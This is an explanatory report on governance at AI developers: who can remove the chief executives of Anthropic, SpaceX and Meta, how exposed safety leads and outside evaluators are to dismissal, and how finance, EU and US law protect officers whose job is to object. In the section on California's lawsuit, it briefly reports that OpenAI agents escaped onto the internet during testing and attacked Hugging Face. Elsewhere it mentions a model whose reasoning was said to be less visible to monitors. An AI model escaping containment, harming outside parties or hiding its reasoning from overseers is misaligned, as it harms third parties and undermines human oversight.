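Under the 2023 terms, a supermajority of stockholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this safeguarded stockholders' interests. The required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. As late as June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. It also described a paper arguing that Anthropic had the better model, though it had not resolved the tension between mission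 and profit. If thezvi reads the prospectus correctly, the power to overrule the trust now belongs to people who work at the company, including the chief executive whom the trust may want to replace.

The employees' vote would matter most in a repeat of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. OpenAI's employees had no formal power, so they threatened to quit. If Anthropic's trustees lost confidence in Amodei and elected new directors who dismissed him, employees could join the founders in voting to overrule the trust. A board that the trust no longer controlled could then rehire him. Employees could vote this way without risking their jobs, so the board would be wise to explain its decision to them before acting.

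Anthropic's investors would have less formal influence. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to thezvi, and so have no vote on general matters. But Microsoft had influence at OpenAI without a vote, and Anthropic depends on its investors for computing, as OpenAI did. Anthropic has agreed to buy $111 billion of computing from Google and $110 billion from Amazon, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. With two large suppliers, it depends less on either than OpenAI did on Microsoft.

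Dismissing a founder could also affect how the Class F share is voted. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the share as giving one vote to each "continuing" founder. If the company's documents define a continuing founder as one who still works at Anthropic, a board that dismissed Amodei would also take away his vote in Founder LLC, and the other six founders would decide how the share is voted.

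### After the founders

The Class F share ends once most of the co-founders are gone. Anthropic's board then becomes staggered, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

This replaces one protection for management with another. As long as the founders have 50.1% of the votes, outsiders cannot win a board election. With a staggered board of seven, outsiders would need at least two annual meetings to win a majority. They would also have to overcome the trust, which elects most of the directors while it holds the Class T share.

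Staggered terms could also slow the trust down, because Delaware law by default requires cause to remove directors who serve them. If Anthropic's charter lets the trust remove Class T directors at any time, the trustees can still change the majority at once. Otherwise, if the directors they chose earlier support the chief executive, the trustees might have to wait for those directors' terms to end before they could act.

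The company has also planned for the loss of the trust. If someone who does not share Anthropic's mission gets control of the Class T stock, the directors must still follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose. But that person could elect directors who interpret the purpose very differently, and those directors would choose the chief executive.

The trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board also gives management some influence over who joins it. Because one holder elects the majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. She therefore helps choose candidates for the board that supervises them both. The trust still elects the Class T directors, so her influence is likely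 to be greatest over the other seats.

### SpaceX and the Class B vote

SpaceX also went public in 2026. It has two main classes of shares: Class A, for ordinary investors, with one vote each, and Class B, for insiders, with ten. Wang and Binnie (2026) reported in April, in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that the company was telling investors Musk could be removed as chief executive, chairman or director only "by the vote of class B holders".

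Fortune (2026) reported that the clause was still in place when SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20, and that Musk held 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. To Vima gives 42.5% and 83.8%. Both voting figures cover all of the company's votes, but the clause depends on how much of the Class B stock he owns.

Either pair of figures gives a minimum for the proportion of Class B shares that Musk owns. Suppose SpaceX had 100 shares and Musk's 42 were all Class B, with ten votes each. If his 420 votes were 79% of the total, the total would be about 532, which is what 48 Class B and 52 Class A shares would have. Musk would own 42 of the 48 Class B shares, or about 88%. If some of his shares are Class A, his proportion of Class B must be higher. On To Vima's figures, it is at least 94%.

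No group of other Class B holders can therefore outvote Musk, and he could sell most of his shares before that changed. At many companies with two classes of shares, a share loses its extra votes when an insider sells it. If SpaceX has that rule, Musk could sell 36 of his 42 imaginary shares. He would then have six Class B shares, and the other insiders would have six between them. If removal takes a majority of the class, he could still block it with 6% of the company's equity and about 29% of its votes. A charter can prevent this by ending an insider's special rights when their holding falls below a minimum. Wang and Binnie quote governance experts who say the full effect of the clause depends on details in SpaceX's founding documents.

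Founders often control listed companies through shares with extra votes, but their boards can usually still dismiss them. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard Law School professor who studies corporate governance, told Wang and Binnie, "This provision is not common." A controlling stockholder normally relies instead on the power to replace the directors.

The difference could matter in a crisis. In an ordinary controlled company, the directors can dismiss the founder and announce their reasons. The founder can then replace them and return, but this takes time and publicly shows that the founder has overruled the board. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, but they can advise him to leave, refuse to approve his plans, or resign.

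As Wang and Binnie report it, the clause makes no exception for misconduct. Even if the directors found that Musk had committed fraud, they would need the Class B holders, and so Musk himself, to agree to his removal.

According to the filing, Musk could also continue to control the election and removal of a majority of the board if he keeps a significant portion of his Class B shares. Large investors objected to these terms before the shares went on sale. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) cited the Class B right to elect directors and defended the principle that investors' votes should be proportional to their holdings.

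### What Texas law adds

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. A higher court later reversed that ruling. The default rule on removing officers is similar in both states.

SpaceX could probably have put much the same clause in a Delaware charter. Being incorporated in Texas makes more difference to the other steps outside investors might take. Sen, Kerber and McGee, reporters at Reuters, describe a series of 2025 amendments to the state's business code that significantly reduce investors' protections. Texas law makes it harder to bid for a company against its management's wishes, campaign for rival directors, remove directors and officers, or put a shareholder proposal to a vote. Sen and colleagues call the new laws largely untested, so it is uncertain how Texas judges will apply them.

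SpaceX's bylaws limit how shareholders can sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*, shareholders must bring every dispute to the Texas Business Court, a new specialist court, and only claims that the court decides it cannot hear go to arbitration. The arbitrators may not base an award on a serious legal error or a clearly wrong finding of fact, and a judge can review the award as thoroughly as a Texas civil judgment. To Vima's less detailed account describes all disputes as going to compulsory arbitration.

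This is a fuller review than most arbitration allows, but shareholders cannot sue as a group in either forum. A small investor who believes the directors were wrong to leave Musk in place would have to pay for a lawsuit alone, and it would usually cost far more than the investor had lost. Even winning would not remove Musk unless the court was willing to override the Class B vote.

### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

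Zuckerberg has the ordinary kind of founder control over Meta that Bebchuk described. When the company went public as Facebook in 2012, he and other early holders had shares with extra votes. The others later sold many of theirs, which concentrated the voting power in his hands. The board can dismiss him, but he can then elect a board that will reinstate him.

In October 2026 Meta announced a plan that would help Zuckerberg keep this control. It plans to give stockholders one new non-voting share for every share they own, effective January 2027. Zuckerberg could then sell the new shares or give them to charity and keep all of his votes. A stockholder challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery within about a week, according to Legal 500. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare are also in court there over an attempt to strengthen their control seven years after the company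 went public. Legal 500 expects Meta's case to end differently from Cloudflare's because Zuckerberg already had control under the charter, and it advises founders to put such terms in place before going public, as Anthropic did.

The chief executives of Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, do not control their companies' shareholder votes. At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so a chief executive needs their support as well as the board's. Microsoft has one vote per share, and its directors answer to a wide range of investors.

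At all three companies, the person who runs the AI laboratory is usually not the company's chief executive. The head of Google DeepMind, for example, works for Alphabet's management and has no shareholder vote or special class of stock to rely on. The rules that protect Zuckerberg do not protect the person who leads Meta's AI research.

### Why severance matters less for these founders

Severance would probably do little to protect the chief executive of a company like Anthropic from removal. Press accounts of its prospectus focus on who controls the votes. It is unclear from them whether Amodei has a severance agreement or a contract that defines cause, but neither would make him much more secure.

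Financial Express, citing the prospectus, reports that he had about 245 million Class A shares on September 30, 2026, a figure that may include some options. Those shares would be worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 that Bercea gives. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave him with about $4 billion. A payout like the $130 million Michael Ovitz received from Disney would be about 3% of that. The cost would not deter the company either, since it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026.

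A term that cancelled unvested shares, or let Anthropic buy back vested ones cheaply, could cost Amodei far more than any severance would pay him. Otherwise, these chief executives rely on the vote for protection against removal.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Limits on the grounds | Vote required | Who can review or undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The corporation's non-employee directors | None reported | Two-thirds, according to Schizer | Delaware courts; the nonprofit, by replacing directors |
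| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | None reported | A majority of directors present, unless its own documents require more | Delaware courts; the founders and employees together, by overruling the trust |
| SpaceX | Holders of Class B shares | None reported | A vote of Class B, of which Musk owns at least 88% | The Texas Business Court or arbitrators, without class actions |
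| Meta | The board | None reported | A majority of directors present, unless its own documents require more | Delaware courts; Zuckerberg, by replacing directors |

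## What protects safety and evaluation leads at AI developers from dismissal?

Safety and evaluation leads have much weaker protection from dismissal than the chief executives they work for. None of the leading developers appears to have a published rule requiring a board vote, stated grounds or an independent review before it dismisses its safety lead. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general covers the company's safety governance in detail but doesn't mention the dismissal of safety staff. Press reports and critics' accounts of the companies' safety policies and Anthropic's prospectus don't describe such a rule either. A private contract or board resolution could still contain one.

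Safety leads therefore depend mostly on whistleblower laws and on whatever access they have to the board.

### Who they work for

OpenAI's head of preparedness runs its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which the company tests models for severe risks and decides which safeguards they need. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the job is in one of the company's departments, which suggests that its holder reports to a manager and not to the board.

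OpenAI's head of preparedness doesn't have the final say on a release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the policy and recommends safeguards. Management then decides, although OpenAI expects it to act on the group's advice, according to AINews. A chief executive who can overrule a safety lead has less need to dismiss one, so job protection would not by itself keep the lead's judgement from being overruled. These arrangements may change. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

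Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven co-founders, took the post in 2024. He is harder to remove than an ordinary employee because the other founders may need his vote in Founder LLC. A successor from outside the founding group would not have that protection. Kaplan also owns a large stake in the company, whose value depends on releasing models.

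Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI seem to spread these decisions across internal councils and managers, which makes it harder to say whom a removal protection would cover. Google DeepMind's London staff have some protection under British law, which requires an employer to have a fair reason, such as misconduct or redundancy, to dismiss someone who has worked there for a qualifying period. An employment tribunal can review a dismissal, though it usually awards money rather than reinstatement.

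### The committees they can reach

A safety lead at OpenAI can try to reach the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded this and other company promises in a memorandum in October 2025, when agreeing not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Under the memorandum, the corporation also effectively needs the committee's approval for its actions on safety and security. On those matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

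The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the corporation's board meetings but cannot serve on that board. In November 2025 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging but found no public evidence that the committee has any staff of its own. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they must learn about a model largely from people management employs and can dismiss.

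The memorandum offers a partial remedy. The corporation must lend the nonprofit the employees it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about that. The committee could ask for a few evaluators to report directly to it. They would still be the corporation's employees, but management would find it hard to remove them without the committee noticing.

It is less clear whether the committee could stop the dismissal of a safety lead. Firing the head of preparedness is arguably an action relating to safety, but the memorandum describes the committee's job as overseeing "processes and practices", and the contract that defines its approval right isn't public. The committee's power over releases is more certain. It could hold a model back until it had heard from the person who objected, which would deal with the danger even if that person had been dismissed.

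A lead who appealed to the nonprofit's full board would mostly be appealing to the same people who supervise Sam Altman at the corporation. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI had until late October to name a second.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither is an Anthropic employee. The report doesn't describe the committee's powers, so it is unclear whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's can.

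In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Accounts of its terms list internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no protection for the staff who run those controls.

### Reporting a danger and refusing to approve a model

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something. A safety lead's main power is to withhold approval, and the law protects that less reliably.

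California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety and evaluation leads fit that description well. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

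An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Employees who win can recover their legal fees. They can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court can grant one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other safety staff from speaking up. These rules make such an order easier to get than usual.

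The safety lead who refuses to approve a model by Friday has not made a report just by refusing. If she also writes to the chief executive that the release would create a specific catastrophic danger, SB 53 probably protects the message. The company could claim that it dismissed her for the refusal and not for the message, but it would have to prove this to the higher standard.

California law protects any employee who refuses to take part in breaking a statute or regulation. SB 53, a separate California law, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Together, these laws probably protect a safety lead who refuses to help release a model because the tests its framework requires are unfinished. They probably don't protect her if the model has passed every required test and she refuses because she thinks the tests are too weak.

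A company can therefore narrow this protection by promising less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. But the campaign Not For Private Gain regards the new policy as the one that exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, and considers it weaker. The campaign notes that the new policy does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and largely leaves out models used only inside the company. If the campaign is right, a safety lead dismissed for insisting on a step the new policy omits could have followed company policy and still have no claim under SB 53.

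New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts safety duties on frontier developers but adds no whistleblower protection like SB 53's. Employees there rely on the state's general labour law, which is unusually helpful to safety leads because it protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal.

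The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former workers, and it treats demotion and the removal of duties as retaliation.

| Law | Who it protects | Does it protect a refusal? | Who has to prove the reason for a dismissal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | Staff responsible for the risk of critical incidents | No | The company, once the employee shows that a report probably contributed |
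| General whistleblower law (California) | Any employee | Yes, if taking part would break the law | The company, once the employee shows that a report or refusal probably contributed |
| General labour law (New York) | Any employee and some contractors | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the activity is illegal or dangerous | The employee |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Workers, contractors and others | Not expressly | The employer, once the worker shows a report and a detriment |

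New York's law also lets a court reinstate the employee. None of these laws stops the model's release while the dispute continues.

A safety lead's report could be especially useful to California's attorney general. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped onto the internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

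### The firings at OpenAI in October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. None of the three was a safety lead, but safety leads depend on staff like them for evidence.

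OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to make its reasoning less visible to people.

OpenAI's security officers asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the officers found some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to the outside researcher. A week later, the company called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

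OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three call these reasons a pretext. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

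Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. The disappearing messages don't settle the dispute, because both leakers and people who fear leaks use them. Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors in a similar form. The three may have committed a policy breach that OpenAI would have overlooked in someone less critical. SB 53's standard of proof is meant for that situation, since it requires a company to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

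Safety and evaluation leads might not be protected when they contact outsiders, however. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who consults an outside expert without permission takes a legal risk, even if the researcher thinks the expert would understand a danger better than a manager would.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. If OpenAI's rules had entitled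 the researchers to written grounds and a hearing before the Safety and Security Committee, the directors could have tested both accounts before the dismissals took effect.

### Earlier dismissals and OpenAI's exit agreements

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and cited an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work.

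Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for moving confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security, and that the memo was part of the reason he was fired. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his firing.

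In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the company said it had fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

In each of these cases, the company cited the person's conduct, and the person suspected that the real reason was an objection they had raised. Outsiders cannot tell from public statements who is right. The cases also cannot show that objectors lose their jobs more often than other staff, because the press is much less likely to cover the firing of someone who never objected.

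OpenAI also used to pressure departing employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that they risked losing vested shares unless they signed a secret, lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, thought he was giving up shares worth most of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the contract term that allowed it. The company dropped the term and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it. While the term was in force, safety staff had a reason to be careful even before they left, because a public dispute with the company could cost them money they thought they had already earned.

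### Losing the work but not the job

A company that wants less resistance from a safety lead can reassign the person instead of dismissing them. At least three people have led preparedness at OpenAI since 2023, and all three moved to other work there. Aleksander Madry moved to a job on AI reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'*. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team and presented the move as his own choice in a post quoted in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

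Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February 2026, led preparedness for about five months. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this and told The Next Web that it still had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now each handle one kind of risk. Scandinaro now works on AI that improves itself.

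One good argument for the change is that a separate risk team can be too far from the engineers who build the models, and people will sometimes ignore its warnings. But a specialist in biological risk may lack the authority that a single head of preparedness had to object to a whole release. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI moved any of the three to silence them. In August 2026, after the reorganisation, the company still slowed work on Astra because of its hacking abilities.

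A company can also deny a team the computing power it needs. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that OpenAI was putting products before safety. Altman conceded that the company had more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team. An evaluation lead is even easier to obstruct, since the company can supply the model too late for proper testing.

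A rule that makes dismissal difficult doesn't prevent any of this, and could even encourage it, unless the rule also covers changes to the person's duties, as Morgan Stanley's old bylaws did for its chief executive. A safety lead's contract could define good reason to include the loss of approval power, staff or an agreed share of computing.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators depend on a developer for access, though not for their jobs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. Their researchers had two days on site at first, and six in total after OpenAI invited them back. On September 12, 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic later signed an agreement that gives METR office space and access to internal systems but excludes sensitive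 subjects such as model design.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the programme to its promise under the White House accord to accept independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The terms limit assessors' access to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and chooses which employees they can speak to. If other employees contact Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about a dismissed colleague would probably hesitate to approach them. OpenAI told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the field has no standards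 yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo has some protection for its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. It can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. thezvi describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

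Press accounts don't explain who can end an assessment early, or on what grounds. Apollo's team of six is due to work inside OpenAI for four months. After that, OpenAI could end the arrangement by not renewing it, without dismissing anyone.

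## How do other fields protect people whose job is to object?

Banks, investment funds and governments have long employed people whose job is to object, and the law protects some of them from dismissal. It often takes the dismissal decision away from the executives whom the person checks, or requires whoever dismisses the person to explain why. It rarely lists permitted grounds for dismissal. The five rules below were in force in 2026.

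| Post | Who must approve a removal | Permitted grounds | Who must be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance chief of a US investment fund | The fund's board, including most of its independent directors | Any lawful ground | Nobody outside the board |
| Compliance chief of a US security-based swap dealer | A majority of the board | Any lawful ground | Nobody outside the board |
| Head of risk at an EU bank | The directors who supervise management | Any lawful ground | At large banks, the regulator, under official guidelines |
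| Data protection officer in the EU | Nobody in particular | Anything except doing the job | Nobody |
| US inspector general | The president alone | Any lawful ground | Both houses of Congress, 30 days before |

### Giving the decision to the board

An American investment fund usually has no employees. A management company, called the adviser, runs the fund for a fee, and the fund's board oversees the adviser on behalf of investors. In 2003 regulators were pursuing advisers that had let favoured clients trade in and out of funds at other investors' expense. According to the SEC's explanation of Rule 38a-1, adopted that year, executives at some advisers had overruled their own compliance staff's objections. Those staff may have had no access to the fund's directors or felt unable to approach them.

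Rule 38a-1 requires each fund to have one chief compliance officer, who reports to the board. Only the board can remove the officer, and a majority of the independent directors must agree, according to the text published by FindLaw. If six of a fund's nine directors are independent, the other three and two independent directors would form a majority of the board, but they would need two more independent directors to remove the officer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules and Regulations, Investment Company Act of 1940* still listed the rule in August 2026.

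The rule doesn't limit the grounds for removal. The officer serves "at the pleasure of the fund's board", as the SEC put it, so the directors can remove her as soon as they lose confidence in her. This protects her from the adviser but makes her more dependent on the board, and the SEC wanted both effects. An officer who hides a serious failure from the directors risks her job, and the SEC thought another fund's board would be unlikely to hire her.

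Other provisions make it harder to pressure the officer by means short of dismissal. The board must approve her pay, including any bonus, so the adviser cannot punish her by cutting it. She meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers in the room. Fund and adviser staff may not coerce or mislead her. The rule also covers removal from her "responsibilities", not just from the post.

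The SEC let the officer remain an employee of the adviser, despite the conflict of interest. It thought that an officer who worked only for the fund would depend on whatever the adviser's senior managers told her, and that they would be unlikely to consult her before making a decision. A safety lead who worked only for a developer's board could have the same problem.

Rule 15Fk-1 protects compliance chiefs less. It applies to firms that deal in security-based swaps, contracts whose value depends on, for example, one company's shares or debt. A majority of the board must approve the compliance chief's removal and pay, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of chief compliance officer for security-based swap dealers*. But those directors don't have to be independent, and the compliance chief may report to the chief executive instead of the board. If executives hold most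 of the board seats, they can still dismiss the person who checks them.

The rule requires the compliance chief's annual report, which the firm must send to the SEC, to describe the money and staff set aside for compliance and any material shortage. An evaluation lead at an AI developer has no similar report in which to record that the company has withheld staff or computing power.

Another American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees dealers in most other swaps. These businesses are very similar, but the commission's rule differs on who can remove the compliance chief. Under that rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), either the board or the firm's senior officer can appoint or remove her, so the chief executive can dismiss her without consulting the directors.

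Under Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2013, a bank cannot remove its head of risk without the prior approval of its "management body in its supervisory function". At a German bank that means the supervisory board, and at a bank with a single board it means the directors who oversee management. The head of risk must also be able to go directly to that body without senior managers' permission. A 2024 revision, which member states had to apply from January 2026, extended the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

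The directive doesn't define what counts as a good reason for removal. Under guidelines from the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank regulators, a significant bank should promptly tell its regulator when it removes its head of risk and give the main reasons. The guidelines don't give the regulator a veto, but it can ask the bank what the head of risk had been warning about.

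### Protecting data protection officers

Companies in the EU that handle personal data on a large scale often have to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they follow the law. Article 38(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids a company from telling this officer how to do the job, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The company doesn't need anyone's approval to dismiss the officer and doesn't have to report the dismissal.

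This protection depends on the company's motive, which is hard to prove because a company that dislikes its officer's advice can cite a reorganisation. German law avoids the problem by requiring just cause for any dismissal of a data protection officer whom the company was obliged to appoint. "Just cause" in the German Civil Code means facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to keep the person even until the notice period ends. The employer must act within two weeks of learning of them. The protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role, so a company can't end the appointment and dismiss the person a month later.

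Leistritz, a German manufacturer, hired a woman called LH in court papers as its head of legal affairs in January 2018. She became its data protection officer two weeks later. On July 13 the company gave her notice, saying it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. She had been there just under six months, too short a time to qualify for Germany's ordinary protection against dismissal.

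The lower courts ruled that the dismissal was invalid because a reorganisation does not count as just cause. Leistritz appealed, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether countries may protect data protection officers more strongly than the GDPR does. If not, Leistritz would win. Most German legal scholars thought countries could. A minority objected that the German rule put economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time once appointed.

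In *Leistritz* (2022), the CJEU sided with the majority, holding that Article 38(3) exists to preserve the officer's independence and does not govern the whole employment relationship. The EU adopted the GDPR under its power to regulate personal data, whereas rules on dismissing employees belong mostly to social policy, where member states can go beyond the EU's minimum standards. Germany could therefore require just cause even for a dismissal unrelated to the officer's data protection work.

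The judges also held that national protection must not undermine the GDPR's aims. It would do so if it prevented a company from dismissing an officer who "no longer possesses the professional qualities required" or who does not do the job as the GDPR requires. An unfit officer who cannot be removed leaves people's data less protected, because the officer occupies the post without doing its work.

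The CJEU did not say how serious an officer's failings must be to justify dismissal. Theft would be just cause under German law, but it is less clear whether slow or mediocre work would be, and German courts have to decide that case by case. In August 2022 the Federal Labour Court held that Leistritz's dismissal of LH was void, so she was still an employee. An American executive in her position would usually have received severance instead.

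The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) applied the same reasoning to a company that removed its data protection officer from the role but kept him as an employee. He also chaired the works council, which represents staff. X-FAB argued that the two roles conflicted and that this was just cause for removing him, according to SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR*. The CJEU held that a conflict arises if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data. In June 2023 the German court accepted that X-FAB had just cause. The German rule therefore stopped a dismissal over a reorganisation but allowed the removal of an officer whose other role conflicted with the job.

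### Requiring the president to give reasons

An inspector general audits and investigates a US federal agency from within. The president can remove an inspector general for any reason but must write to both houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand with "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The same rule applies to a transfer to another post.

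An earlier version of the law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, required only "the reasons" for a removal. In 2020 President Trump removed two inspectors general with letters that gave little explanation beyond his lost confidence in them. Congress then required more detail. The 30-day rule was still the law in August 2026, according to Legis1.

On the fifth day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without notice. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for the reasons he had not given. CBS News reported that they had received no answer by the time a court ruled on the firings.

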